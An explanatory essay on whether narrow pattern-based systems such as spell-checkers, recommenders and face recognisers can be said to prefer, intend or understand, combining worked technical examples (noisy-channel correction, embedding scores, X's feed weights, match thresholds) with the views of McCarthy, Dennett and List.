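# Whether narrow pattern-based systems have preferences, intentions or understanding

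## The question and the terms it depends on

Spell-checkers, recommenders and face recognisers are programs that each do one kind of task by applying patterns. Programmers write some of those patterns by hand, and computers extract the rest from large collections of examples. People often describe such programs with words they normally use for minds, as in "the spell-checker thinks I meant another word", "the feed wants me to keep watching" or "the camera system prefers some faces".

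Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to interpret sentences like these. The remark that the spell-checker "thinks" may be literally true, if the program has something like an opinion about what the writer meant. It may be shorthand for the fact that the program gave another word a higher score than the word on the screen. Or it may be a misleading mistake. The same three readings are possible for the feed that "wants" and the camera that "prefers", and the correct reading may differ from one sentence to another.

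The choice of words matters in practice. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre's argument that calling AI systems "agents" can confuse people about responsibility, trust and moral standing. Cossette-Lefebvre made the argument at a May 2026 symposium on agency held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium.

### What makes a system narrow

The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines narrow AI as AI that is "focused on defined tasks" and addresses a specific problem, and general AI as AI that handles a broad range of tasks acceptably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws roughly the same line, defining general-purpose systems as those that perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the familiar example. The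 boundary is a little blurred, since the report also counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related tasks.

A narrow system can be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, counts self-driving cars as narrow. Narrowness also doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton credit driverless vehicles with considerable autonomy, but note that researchers do not usually class image-recognition programs as agents, because those programs take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. Both kinds of system are narrow, so we have to ask the question about minds separately for each system.

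A narrow pattern-based system is a program that does one kind of task by applying statistical patterns or rules. A spell-checker flags probable errors and suggests likely replacements. A recommender scores the items in a catalogue by how a user will probably respond to them, and shows that user the highest-scoring ones. A face recogniser measures how similar two face images are and reports whether they probably show the same person.

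### The vocabulary of machine learning

Some narrow systems use rules that a programmer wrote. Most modern ones get their patterns from training, which adjusts a system's internal numbers so that its outputs on example data score better on a chosen measure. In a neural network, a common design made of layers of simple connected units, these numbers are called weights, and each sets the strength of one connection.

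Suppose a recommender has to predict how many minutes a viewer will spend on a cooking video. It predicts four, and the viewer watches for nine. A common way to score the error is to square the difference, which gives 25. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the same input would yield, say, five minutes, which lowers the squared error to 16. Repeating this over a very large number of examples produces a system that predicts fairly well for videos and viewers outside the training data, without anyone having to write down what makes a cooking video appealing.

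The objective is the measure that training improves. For the recommender it might be accuracy in predicting watch time, and for a face recogniser the number of correct matches. People choose the objective, and ISO/IEC accordingly define an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". Yet the same vocabulary defines an AI agent as something that acts "to achieve its goals". Much of the dispute over wanting and intending is about whether the finished system has a goal of its own, as the word "its" suggests, and the use of an objective in training does not settle that.

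An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, a user or a face, so that similar things get similar lists. In a toy version with two numbers each, a cooking video might be (0.9, 0.1), a baking video (0.8, 0.2) and a football match (0.1, 0.9). The distance between cooking and baking is about 0.14, and the distance between cooking and football is about 1.13. Real embeddings are much longer, and their individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

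A threshold is a score, chosen by people, above which an output is shown or acted on. If a face recogniser gives two photographs a similarity of 0.82, the operator sees a match when the threshold is 0.80 but not when it is 0.85, even though the weights are the same.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its own actions, often over many steps. The recommender in the cooking example learned from records of what viewers had done. Under reinforcement learning, it would instead show a video, receive a reward if, for instance, the viewer came back the following week, and shift its later choices towards those that had led to rewards. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, told the IVADO symposium that this captures some aspects of agency, though designers still specify the goal from outside.

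"Training" and "learning" began as metaphors. The computer scientist Audrey Durand observed at the same symposium that researchers have long spoken of training models without implying that machines learn as people do. ISO/IEC similarly use "understanding" and "decisions" throughout their vocabulary but disclaim any intention to anthropomorphise, and add that "knowledge" in AI does not imply the cognitive act of understanding. Such a disclaimer specifies what engineers mean by a word but leaves open whether the ordinary meaning also applies.

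### Deciding, preferring, intending and understanding

"Preference", "intention" and "understanding" each have a thin sense, which requires only a certain pattern of behavior, and a demanding sense, which also depends on what underlies that pattern.

In the thin sense, to decide is to select and start a behaviour because it does better than the alternatives on some criterion, which is roughly how Chai and Railton define decision-making. A shopper who drifts towards the shortest queue has decided in this sense, and may not remember doing it. In the demanding sense, to decide is to settle a question for reasons that one can give and stand by, as a nurse does who weighs two job offers for a week, accepts one and explains the choice to the other hospital. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, stressed at the IVADO symposium that human judgement is an accountable activity,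 which the person can justify and defend. Settling a question also takes more than ranking the options. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued against a rival theory on the grounds that people can choose even when they know that neither option is best, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains. The nurse may find the two jobs level and still pick one. Breaking a tie does not by itself separate the two senses, since a sorting program does it by taking whichever item comes first in the list, but the nurse also takes on a commitment.

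The term "preference" needs a closer look because scholars have disagreed about it for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, and philosophers still argue about which notion economists use. Christoph Fehige's *Preferences* (2006), in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory, lists several accounts of what a preference is, including a mere tendency to act, a possible cause of action, and a tendency to feel.

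These correspond closely to three senses of the word, and Fehige's example of a person who prefers health to illness illustrates all three. A thin preference is a steady tendency to output one thing over another, as when she goes running every morning. A functional preference is a state that steers behaviour towards an outcome across changing conditions. When an injury stops her running, she takes up swimming, and when the pool closes, she buys a rowing machine. A felt preference is caring how things turn out, as when she is relieved that a test comes back clear. One sense can apply without the others. Someone may run out of habit, with no thought of health, and a bedridden patient may long for health but be unable to do anything about it. People also have preferences about which lottery ticket wins, although they cannot choose the winner.

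A system can easily have preferences in the thin sense. If a recommender ranks videos by a single score, and video A outranks B and B outranks C, then A must outrank C. Many theorists regard this property, transitivity, as a requirement of rational preference, and people sometimes violate it. A standard example is a stamp collector who would pay to swap stamp B for A, C for B, and A for C, and so could go on paying forever. An orderly ranking is therefore poor evidence that a system has preferences in anything beyond the thin sense. Fehige adds that if a preference is only a tendency to behave in some way, citing the preference cannot explain the behaviour. In the thin sense, "the camera system prefers some faces" describes a pattern in the outputs without explaining it.

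In a thin sense, intending is close to what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called the primitive sign of wanting, which is "trying to get". A diner who reaches for the salt while talking about something else intends in this sense. Bratman's work is the standard source for the demanding sense. *Two Faces of Intention* describes people as "planning creatures" who often settle in advance on what they will do. On his account, even the strongest desire is not yet an intention, because an intention involves commitment. It controls conduct, is not readily reconsidered and serves as a starting point for working out means. A woman who decides in March to run a marathon in October, books the time off and turns down a conflicting trip has an intention in this sense well before the race.

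That description does not mention feeling, and AI researchers have tried to write it into specifications. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) characterised an artificial agent's commitment by the conditions under which the agent may drop a goal. A program could in principle meet such a specification, so the demanding sense of intending does not exclude machines by definition. But intending a result in this sense takes more than foreseeing it. In a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention, a man paid to pump water into a house carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. He may neither want nor intend the harm, though many would still say that he poisons the household intentionally. If a person can knowingly cause an effect without intending it, then showing that a system has some effect on its users does not establish that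 it intended one.

In the thin sense, understanding is getting the right answers across a range of cases. Chicken-sexers can sort chicks by sex this way without being able to say what they base their judgments on. Many philosophers would call that knowledge but not understanding, a word they reserve for grasping what something is or why it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will or won't affect the others. This more demanding sense applies to ordinary cases too, since anyone who sees that the coffee spilled because a knee bumped the table understands why it spilled. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands in either sense. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how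 a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong.

### What fixing the terms can settle

Suppose one person complains that the camera system prefers some faces, meaning that it makes more errors with one group of people than with another. A second person replies that it prefers nothing, meaning that it does not care who gets through the door. They can agree on every fact about the system, because the first person is using "prefers" in the thin sense and the second in the felt sense. Once they notice this, their disagreement ends or becomes one about which word is less misleading. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher, argued at the IVADO symposium that many disagreements about AI agency are translation problems of this sort. Durand similarly worried that the words "wanting", "thinking" and "deciding" blur the difference between a metaphor and a genuine claim.

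Some disagreements remain even after the terms are translated. Two speakers at the symposium, Bergerot and the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, set nearly the same conditions for agency: an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, act on them more than they act on it, and have outcomes that matter to it. Bergerot found rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning systems and concluded that agency comes in degrees. Barandiaran concluded that living things meet the conditions in ways that current AI does not, and suggested calling current AI intelligence without agency. They disagreed mainly over what it takes for an outcome to matter to something.

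Answers to the leftover question fall into four main groups, and a person can consistently hold one view about intending and another about preferring.

- Daniel Dennett and those who follow him hold that a mental description is right when it predicts well, so that treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) can be justified where predicting it from how people built it to work (the design stance) is too laborious.
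- Others hold that a system's internal states have only derived meaning, which people lend them as they lend it to words on a page, and lack the original meaning that a belief or a desire has whatever anyone makes of it.
- On another view wanting and intending require agency, which systems can have to a greater or lesser degree.
- The most restrictive view is that nothing prefers anything unless it can feel, or has a living body to keep going.

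## How a spell-checker, a recommender and a face recogniser work

This section follows each program from input to output because the four views disagree partly about what happens in between. The spell-checker, the recommender and the face recogniser all compute scores, then act on the highest score or on any score above a cut-off. They differ in where the scores come from and in which numbers a person chose.

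### The spell-checker

A spell-checker first compares each word in a text with a stored dictionary and flags the words that are missing from it. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cite a test in which a dictionary of 100,000 words contained only 73% of the distinct words in a set of web searches. The missing words included "google", "xbox" and "mallorca". If someone complains that the spell-checker "doesn't know" one of these words, the word is missing from its dictionary.

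Next the program looks for real words that resemble the flagged one. Resemblance can be measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. "Graffe" is one change away from "giraffe" (add an i) and three away from "grail". Most misspellings involve a single change, so many programs consider only words one change away, and count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change.

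That can leave several candidates, and the program needs a way to rank them. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), three researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, supplied one in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. They assumed that a typist knows which word he or she wants, and that some noise creeps in on the way to the keyboard. Given a typed string t, their program picks the word c that maximises

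P(c) × P(t | c)

The first factor, the prior, is the probability that a writer wants the word c, and it is higher for common words. The second is the probability that someone who wants c will type t. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of c given t equals the product of these two factors divided by P(t). Since P(t) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it when ranking them.

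Kernighan and colleagues estimated the prior by counting how often each word appeared in 44 million words of Associated Press newswire from 1988. They added one to each count so that a word absent from the newswire would not get a probability of zero. For the second factor, they needed to know how often typists make each slip, such as leaving out a t after a c. They had no list of errors paired with corrections, so they began by assuming that all slips were equally likely. They then ran the program over the newswire, counted the slips that its corrections implied, and repeated the process with the new counts.

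Their showcase is the typo "acress", which is one slip away from six different words.

| Word the writer may have wanted | Slip | Count in the newswire | P("acress" given the word) | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actress | t left out | 1,343 | 55 in 470,000 | 37% |
| acres | extra s after the e | 2,879 | 417 in 13,000,000 | 21% |
| acres | extra s after the s | 2,879 | 205 in 6,000,000 | 23% |
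| across | e typed for o | 8,436 | 93 in 10,000,000 | 18% |
| access, caress, cress | various | 2,280, 4 and 0 | all below 2 in 1,000,000 | under 1% |

For "actress", the prior is 1,344 divided by 44 million, or about 0.00003, and the probability of the slip is about 0.00012. Their product is roughly 3.6 billionths. The products for all the candidates add up to about 9.7 billionths, which gives "actress" a probability of 37%. "Across" is six times as common but much less likely to be mistyped as "acress". "Acres" has the highest probability, 45% after rounding, because two different slips can turn it into "acress".

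The program was wrong. The intended word was "actress", as the newswire had described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour has defined her". Kernighan and colleagues chose the example because it illustrates all four kinds of slip that their program handles (a letter left out, added, replaced or swapped with its neighbour), and they called it unusually difficult. The method did fairly well in general. They took typos with exactly two candidates and asked three people to judge which word the writer had intended. In the 332 cases where at least two judges agreed on one of the candidates, the program chose the same word 87% of the time. The figure was 77% using the prior alone, 80% using the slip probabilities alone, and 52% using a rule that always took the alphabetically first candidate. The program's percentages were also fairly accurate as probabilities.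 Candidates with a score of around 90% were right about that often, so when a user says that such a program is "pretty sure" I meant "absorb", the remark corresponds to something measurable.

The probabilities the program assigns depend heavily on the text its word counts come from. Jurafsky and Martin reworked the "acress" case using the original table of slips but word counts from a newer and broader collection of about 404 million words. This time "across" came first, narrowly ahead of "actress". Anyone who had said that the program "thinks I meant acres" would now have to say that it "thinks I meant across", although the typo and the rule had not changed.

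The human judges could see the surrounding text, which the program could not, and they were very reluctant to answer without it. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, therefore added statistics about neighbouring words. Context helped only with careful estimates for word combinations that did not appear in the newswire, and some of the estimation techniques they tried were useless. Jurafsky and Martin use two neighbouring words to correct "acress". In their data, "whose" follows "actress" about once in a thousand times and follows "across" about six times in a million. Multiplying such figures into the score makes "actress" roughly 2,000 times as probable as "across".

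Context also lets a spell-checker catch typos that happen to be real words, which a dictionary lookup misses. These make up an estimated 25% to 40% of all spelling errors. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so "two of thew" passes the lookup. The program compares the chance that the writer meant "thew" with the chance that the writer meant "the" and mistyped it, using an assumed rate of typing errors. If people mistype one word in twenty, "the" scores about 35 times as high as "thew". If they mistype only one word in a thousand, and each possible slip becomes rarer in proportion, "thew" scores higher. A person sets this rate, and can set it differently for phone messages and printed books.

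A neural corrector replaces the tables of counts with a neural network. Developers typically train it on pairs of sentences, one with errors and one without, and the network learns to turn the first into the second. It can take the whole sentence into account instead of a word or two on either side. But nobody can look up how often e replaces o, because that information is spread across the network's weights. Apple announced in 2023 that autocorrect on the iPhone would use a transformer, the network design behind chatbots, which relates each part of a sequence to the others.

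A spell-checker also needs a rule for when to act on its scores. One that always substitutes the most probable word will replace unusual surnames with common nouns. Jurafsky and Martin describe systems that suggest a correction only if it is more probable than the typed word by a set margin. If the margin is 100 to 1, the system does not suggest a correction that is 60 times as probable as the typed word. Developers also decide whether the program underlines a word or replaces it, and which strings, such as numbers, it must ignore. A program can add a word to its dictionary when a user rejects a correction, and a phone can use names from the owner's address book.

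### The recommender

A recommender starts from records of what people did. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that most platforms have few explicit ratings and rely on behaviour such as purchases, searches and the time someone spends on an item. The earliest systems used these records directly. To find a film for Peter, they looked up users who had liked the same films as he had and counted which other films those users had liked.

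From about 2006, a method based on embeddings largely replaced the earlier method, helped by a public competition Netflix ran to improve its predictions. Each user and each item gets an embedding, which in the systems of that period was usually a list of 20 to 100 numbers. The system predicts a user's score for an item by multiplying their two lists position by position and adding up the results, a calculation called the inner product.

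With two numbers each, take a user at (0.9, 0.1), the baking video at (0.8, 0.2) and the football match at (0.1, 0.9):

- For the baking video, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
- For the football match, the score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The recommender puts the baking video first. Training produced the two numbers just by fitting the predictions to the records, even though the numbers look like an interest in food and an interest in sport.

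Suppose this user watches the whole football match, and the log records that as a response of 1. The prediction was 0.18, so the error is 0.82. A simple training rule multiplies the match's embedding by a tenth of the error and adds the result to the user's embedding. The user's embedding moves from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.91, 0.17), and the score for the match rises from 0.18 to about 0.25. A full training step would adjust the match's embedding as well. After many millions of such steps, people who watch similar things have similar embeddings, and so do things that similar people watch.

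A large platform chooses recommendations in two stages, because it can't run an elaborate calculation on every item in its catalogue each time someone opens the app. The first stage, candidate selection, cuts millions of items down to a manageable number. De Pasquale and colleagues call the "two-tower" design the standard one for this stage. One network computes an embedding for the user, a second computes one for each item, and a fast search then finds the items whose embeddings are closest to the user's.

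In the second stage, a larger model predicts several user responses to each candidate, and a formula combines them into one score. Suppose video A has a 30% chance of a click and an expected watch time of two minutes, while video B has a 10% chance of a click and an expected watch time of six minutes. If the formula gives clicks a weight of 1 and each minute a weight of 0.02, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.22. If the weight of a minute rises to 0.1, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.70, so the feed shows B first, even though the predictions and the trained models are unchanged.

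### A published case: the feed on X

Most companies keep such formulas secret, but in August 2026 X (formerly Twitter) published a large part of the code for its default "For You" feed. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the release included the parameters that set the weight of different signals. It left out the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model themselves before the release.

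One component of the feed collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts likely to interest that user. A transformer named Phoenix then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that Phoenix, in the January 2026 version, bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

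A weighted sum turns the probabilities into a score. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the weights in the August release:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |

Predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower the score. The weights multiply probabilities for one particular viewer, so one shared link does not cancel out 40 likes. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the chances for a post about a change in the tax rules are 5%, 2% and 1%, it scores 0.025 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.325. The tax post ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to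 like the photo.

X also applies rules before and after the scoring, which filter out older posts and limit how many posts by the same author appear in a feed. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the program finally selects 50 posts and shows 35. The extra 15 are there to replace any that fail a late check on whether X may display them.

People say that X's feed "prefers" shares to likes. This preference is a weighting in a settings file, which someone at the company entered and could change at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, on an earlier release of the code, notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently. By contrast, training produced the estimate that a given user has a 2% chance of replying to a given post, without any employee considering that figure.

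### Predicting the next response and optimising a series

Phoenix predicts how a user will respond to each post, and a formula ranks the posts by those predictions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning would instead be trained to maximise total reward over a long series of recommendations, and the two approaches can lead to opposite choices.

A hypothetical video app can show a viewer either thrillers or documentaries on each visit. If it shows thrillers, he watches for five minutes per visit, and there is a 50% chance that he comes back after each one. If it shows documentaries, he watches for four minutes, with an 80% chance that he comes back. A system that ranks by watch time on the current visit shows thrillers. Over all his visits, however, thrillers yield an average total of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 minutes, while documentaries yield 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + ... = 20 minutes. A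 system trained on the total would learn to show documentaries, provided that it had tried both often enough.

The two approaches also represent the user differently. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) points out that many standard methods treat a person's tastes as fixed quantities to be discovered. These methods therefore leave out any effect that the recommendations have on those tastes. Reinforcement learning treats the user's tastes as a state that can change over time. Bandit algorithms, which some news and music services use, fall between the two. They learn from the response to each of their own recommendations, and sometimes recommend an item only to collect data on the response, but the common versions still treat tastes as fixed.

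Reinforcement learning best fits the suspicion that a feed has plans for its users, but few feeds seem to use it. De Pasquale and colleagues describe these methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, and say that sparse data and delayed feedback make it hard to optimise for long-term outcomes. The distinction between reinforcement learning and ordinary prediction is less sharp in practice than in the video example, because a company can add a prediction such as "will open the app tomorrow" to an ordinary weighted sum of predictions. The system then takes a later outcome into account without having learned from the results of a long series of its own actions.

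### The face recogniser

Face recognition usually begins with detection, in which a model scans the image and draws a box around anything that looks like a face. To align the face, the program then locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until they are in standard positions. Without this step, a tilted head could mean that two photographs of the same person give the next stage very different inputs.

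A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, often of several hundred numbers. In one common training method, each example has three photographs, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the weights until the embeddings of the two photographs of the same person are closer to each other than to the third, by a margin that the developers set. The training photographs usually don't include the people the network will later have to recognise, but the network learns a way of placing faces that works for them too, much as a recommender can place a new video.

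To compare two faces, the program measures how similar their embeddings are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the embeddings (0.60, 0.80) and (0.92, 0.38) have an inner product of 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.38 = 0.856. Dividing by their lengths, 1.00 and about 0.995, gives a similarity of about 0.86. The program would return this pair as a match if its threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9.

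These figures are illustrative, and a real score of 0.86 would mean little without the name of the product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that some developers score similarity from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000. Often, a threshold cannot be reused even with the next version of the same algorithm.

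NIST also warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. A spell-checker's scores estimate how likely each word is, but a face recogniser's score measures how similar two images are, without accounting for how likely they were to show the same person before the comparison. Suppose a shop's system wrongly raises an alert for one in every thousand visitors who are not on its watchlist, and catches 95% of those who are. If a million people visit and 100 of them are on the list, the system raises 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten is correct. At an airport gate where nearly every traveller is on the passenger list, almost all the matches from the same software at the same threshold would be correct.

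The risk of a false match in a search also grows with the size of the stored collection, which engineers call the gallery. Checking a traveller against her passport takes one comparison, but searching for a stranger means comparing the face with everyone in the gallery, and each comparison could produce a false match. If one comparison in a million is wrong, and the errors are independent, a search through 350,000 photographs will return at least one wrong person about 30% of the time.

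The operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery. NIST explains that operators usually start from a false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. To find the threshold that gives this rate, they can run many searches for people known to be absent from the gallery and measure how often the system still returns somebody at each candidate threshold. The acceptable rate may depend on a security requirement or on how many alerts the staff have time to check. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, although the same threshold can give different error rates for different groups. Police investigations may use no threshold. Instead, the software lists the most similar faces in order, and a human examiner judges whether any of them is the right person.

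### What people choose and what training settles

In each system, people chose some of the numbers, and a calculation on data produced the others. Descriptions of these programs as having minds can refer to either kind. "X's feed prefers shares" refers to a number that somebody chose, while "the feed has decided that I like baking" refers to the result of training. The two kinds are not fully separate. Developers often use data to choose a weight or a threshold, testing several values and keeping whichever works best. The results of training also depend on which records the developers collected and what millions of users clicked.

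| | Spell-checker | Recommender | Face recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data that people choose** | The dictionary and the text from which the program takes its counts, or pairs of faulty and corrected sentences | Which user actions to log, and which records to train on | The training photographs, and the gallery to search |
| **Objective that people choose** | To find the word the writer most probably wanted | To predict each response accurately, with weights that state how much each response counts; under reinforcement learning, a reward to maximise over time | To place photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people |
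| **Threshold that people choose** | How far a correction must beat the typed word, and whether to underline or replace | How many items to show, and which to filter out | The similarity at which a pair counts as a match, usually set from an acceptable false-alarm rate |
| **What training settles** | How common each word is, how likely each slip is and which words tend to occur together | The embeddings of users and items, and the probability of each response | How the network turns a face into an embedding, and therefore which faces get similar scores |

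## The view that a mental description is right when it predicts well

Someone who says a spell-checker "thinks I meant 'the'" can usually predict what it will do next, even if they know nothing about dictionaries or slip probabilities. Some philosophers and computer scientists count this success in favor of the description. In the strongest version of their view, a thing has beliefs and wants if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does.

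### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something when the words express the same information about the machine as they would about a person. He added that saying so is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

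McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heating alone. He gives it three possible beliefs ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. On this description, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 turns the heat on because it believes the room is too cold. McCarthy gives it no other beliefs, including about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

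McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But describing a thermostat as having beliefs is useful when something goes wrong. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. The same description also applies to thermostats with few parts in common, since one with a bending metal strip and one with a digital sensor can both "believe" that a room is too cold.

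McCarthy made a similar case for describing programs in mental terms, even when the programmer has the complete code. People usually can't observe a program's exact state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. Complexity alone doesn't justify such descriptions, though. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he found it hard to think of any beliefs to ascribe to them.

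McCarthy's condition for legitimacy is harder to meet than his condition for usefulness. If I say that a copy-editor believes I meant "the", I convey that she will write "the", but also that she will change her mind if I tell her otherwise. If I say the same of a simple spell-checker, I convey only that it will write "the". McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to debate objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". This policy lets him ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat, but it also means that "believes" tells us much less about a thermostat than about a person.

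### Dennett's three stances

McCarthy argued that people may speak of a machine's beliefs. Dennett, who had been developing his own account since *Intentional Systems* (1971), made a stronger claim about what it is to have a belief. His *True Believers* (1981) starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores those details and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock does not work as designed, so we have to go back to physics to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

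Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. She first works out which beliefs it ought to have, mostly truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. She then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. She would predict, for example, that a chess program will not take her knight if it would lose a rook as a result. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, and the intentional stance often narrows them down to about half a dozen with some merit.

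Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his view, no further fact separates systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely convenient to describe as having them.

One objection is that this makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict human behaviour from the movements of particles, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. On this view, people would seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and what those ways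 have in common is that he wanted the shares. Dennett held that whether the intentional stance works is an objective matter, even though people can choose whether to take it.

Dennett thought the thermostat's beliefs were barely about temperature, because the same device, attached to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be much harder to put to another use, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about heat and the room it was in. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's argument on the forum LessWrong, he saw no "magic moment" between thermostats and people when genuine representation begins. John Searle's objection, that a machine's states mean something only to the people who use it, would apply however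 well the description predicted the machine's behaviour.

### List's test

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, one that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. Passing this test is one of his three conditions for free will, along with having alternatives to choose from and control over one's actions. His draft from late 2024 set a higher bar, requiring that this view of the system be "explanatorily indispensable". A spell-checker fails the earlier test, because an engineer can explain its corrections with a dictionary and some scores, without mentioning beliefs. Whether it passes the later test is more debatable, since a user may have good reasons to mention beliefs even if the engineer does not.

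List also allows a more cautious reading of Dennett, on which a successful explanation is evidence of agency but doesn't define it. List compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On this reading, predictive success can mislead, as a licence can when its holder has forgotten how to drive.

List judges whether a system controls its actions by asking whether the best explanation of its behavior always refers to the algorithm's low-level workings or sometimes refers to high-level states such as goals. This can be hard to answer for narrow systems. For example, the weight that X's feed gives to copied links is a setting in the algorithm, but "the feed values shared links" describes the same setting in the language of goals.

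### Predicting a spell-checker by both stances

Suppose an email program has a spell-checker that automatically replaces any word missing from its dictionary. It ranks corrections as Kernighan and colleagues' program did, without looking at neighbouring words, and it ignores capital letters.

A user types "I'll send teh report". Taking the intentional stance, she treats the spell-checker as wanting the message to contain the words she meant and believing that she meant "the". She expects it to write "the", and it does. The same reasoning works for "adn" and "recieve". She will be right about most of the typos she makes in a day without knowing anything about the dictionary or the scores.

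Next she writes to a colleague, beginning "Dear Ms Teh", and the program changes this to "Dear Ms The". Teh is a Chinese surname found in Malaysia and Singapore, and she typed it correctly. The name is also in the address line and at the bottom of the message she is answering, and she has already reversed this change twice. A rational agent that wanted the words she meant, and had this information, would leave the name alone.

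This is easy to predict from the design stance. "Teh" is missing from the dictionary and is one letter swap away from "the", the most common English word. The design stance also predicts that if she adds the name to the dictionary, the program will leave the greeting alone but also let "teh report" through, because it only checks whether a word is in the dictionary. We would expect an assistant who had just learned a colleague's name to still correct "teh report".

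A defender of the mental description can add that the program doesn't know Teh is a name. The description then predicts the greeting correctly. But Dennett requires a special story before we call an agent ignorant of something its experience has made available. Here the story would be that the program consults only a list of words and never reads the address line, which is an explanation from the design stance. The defense also fails once the name is in the dictionary, because we would then have to say that by learning a name the program forgot that Teh can be a typo.

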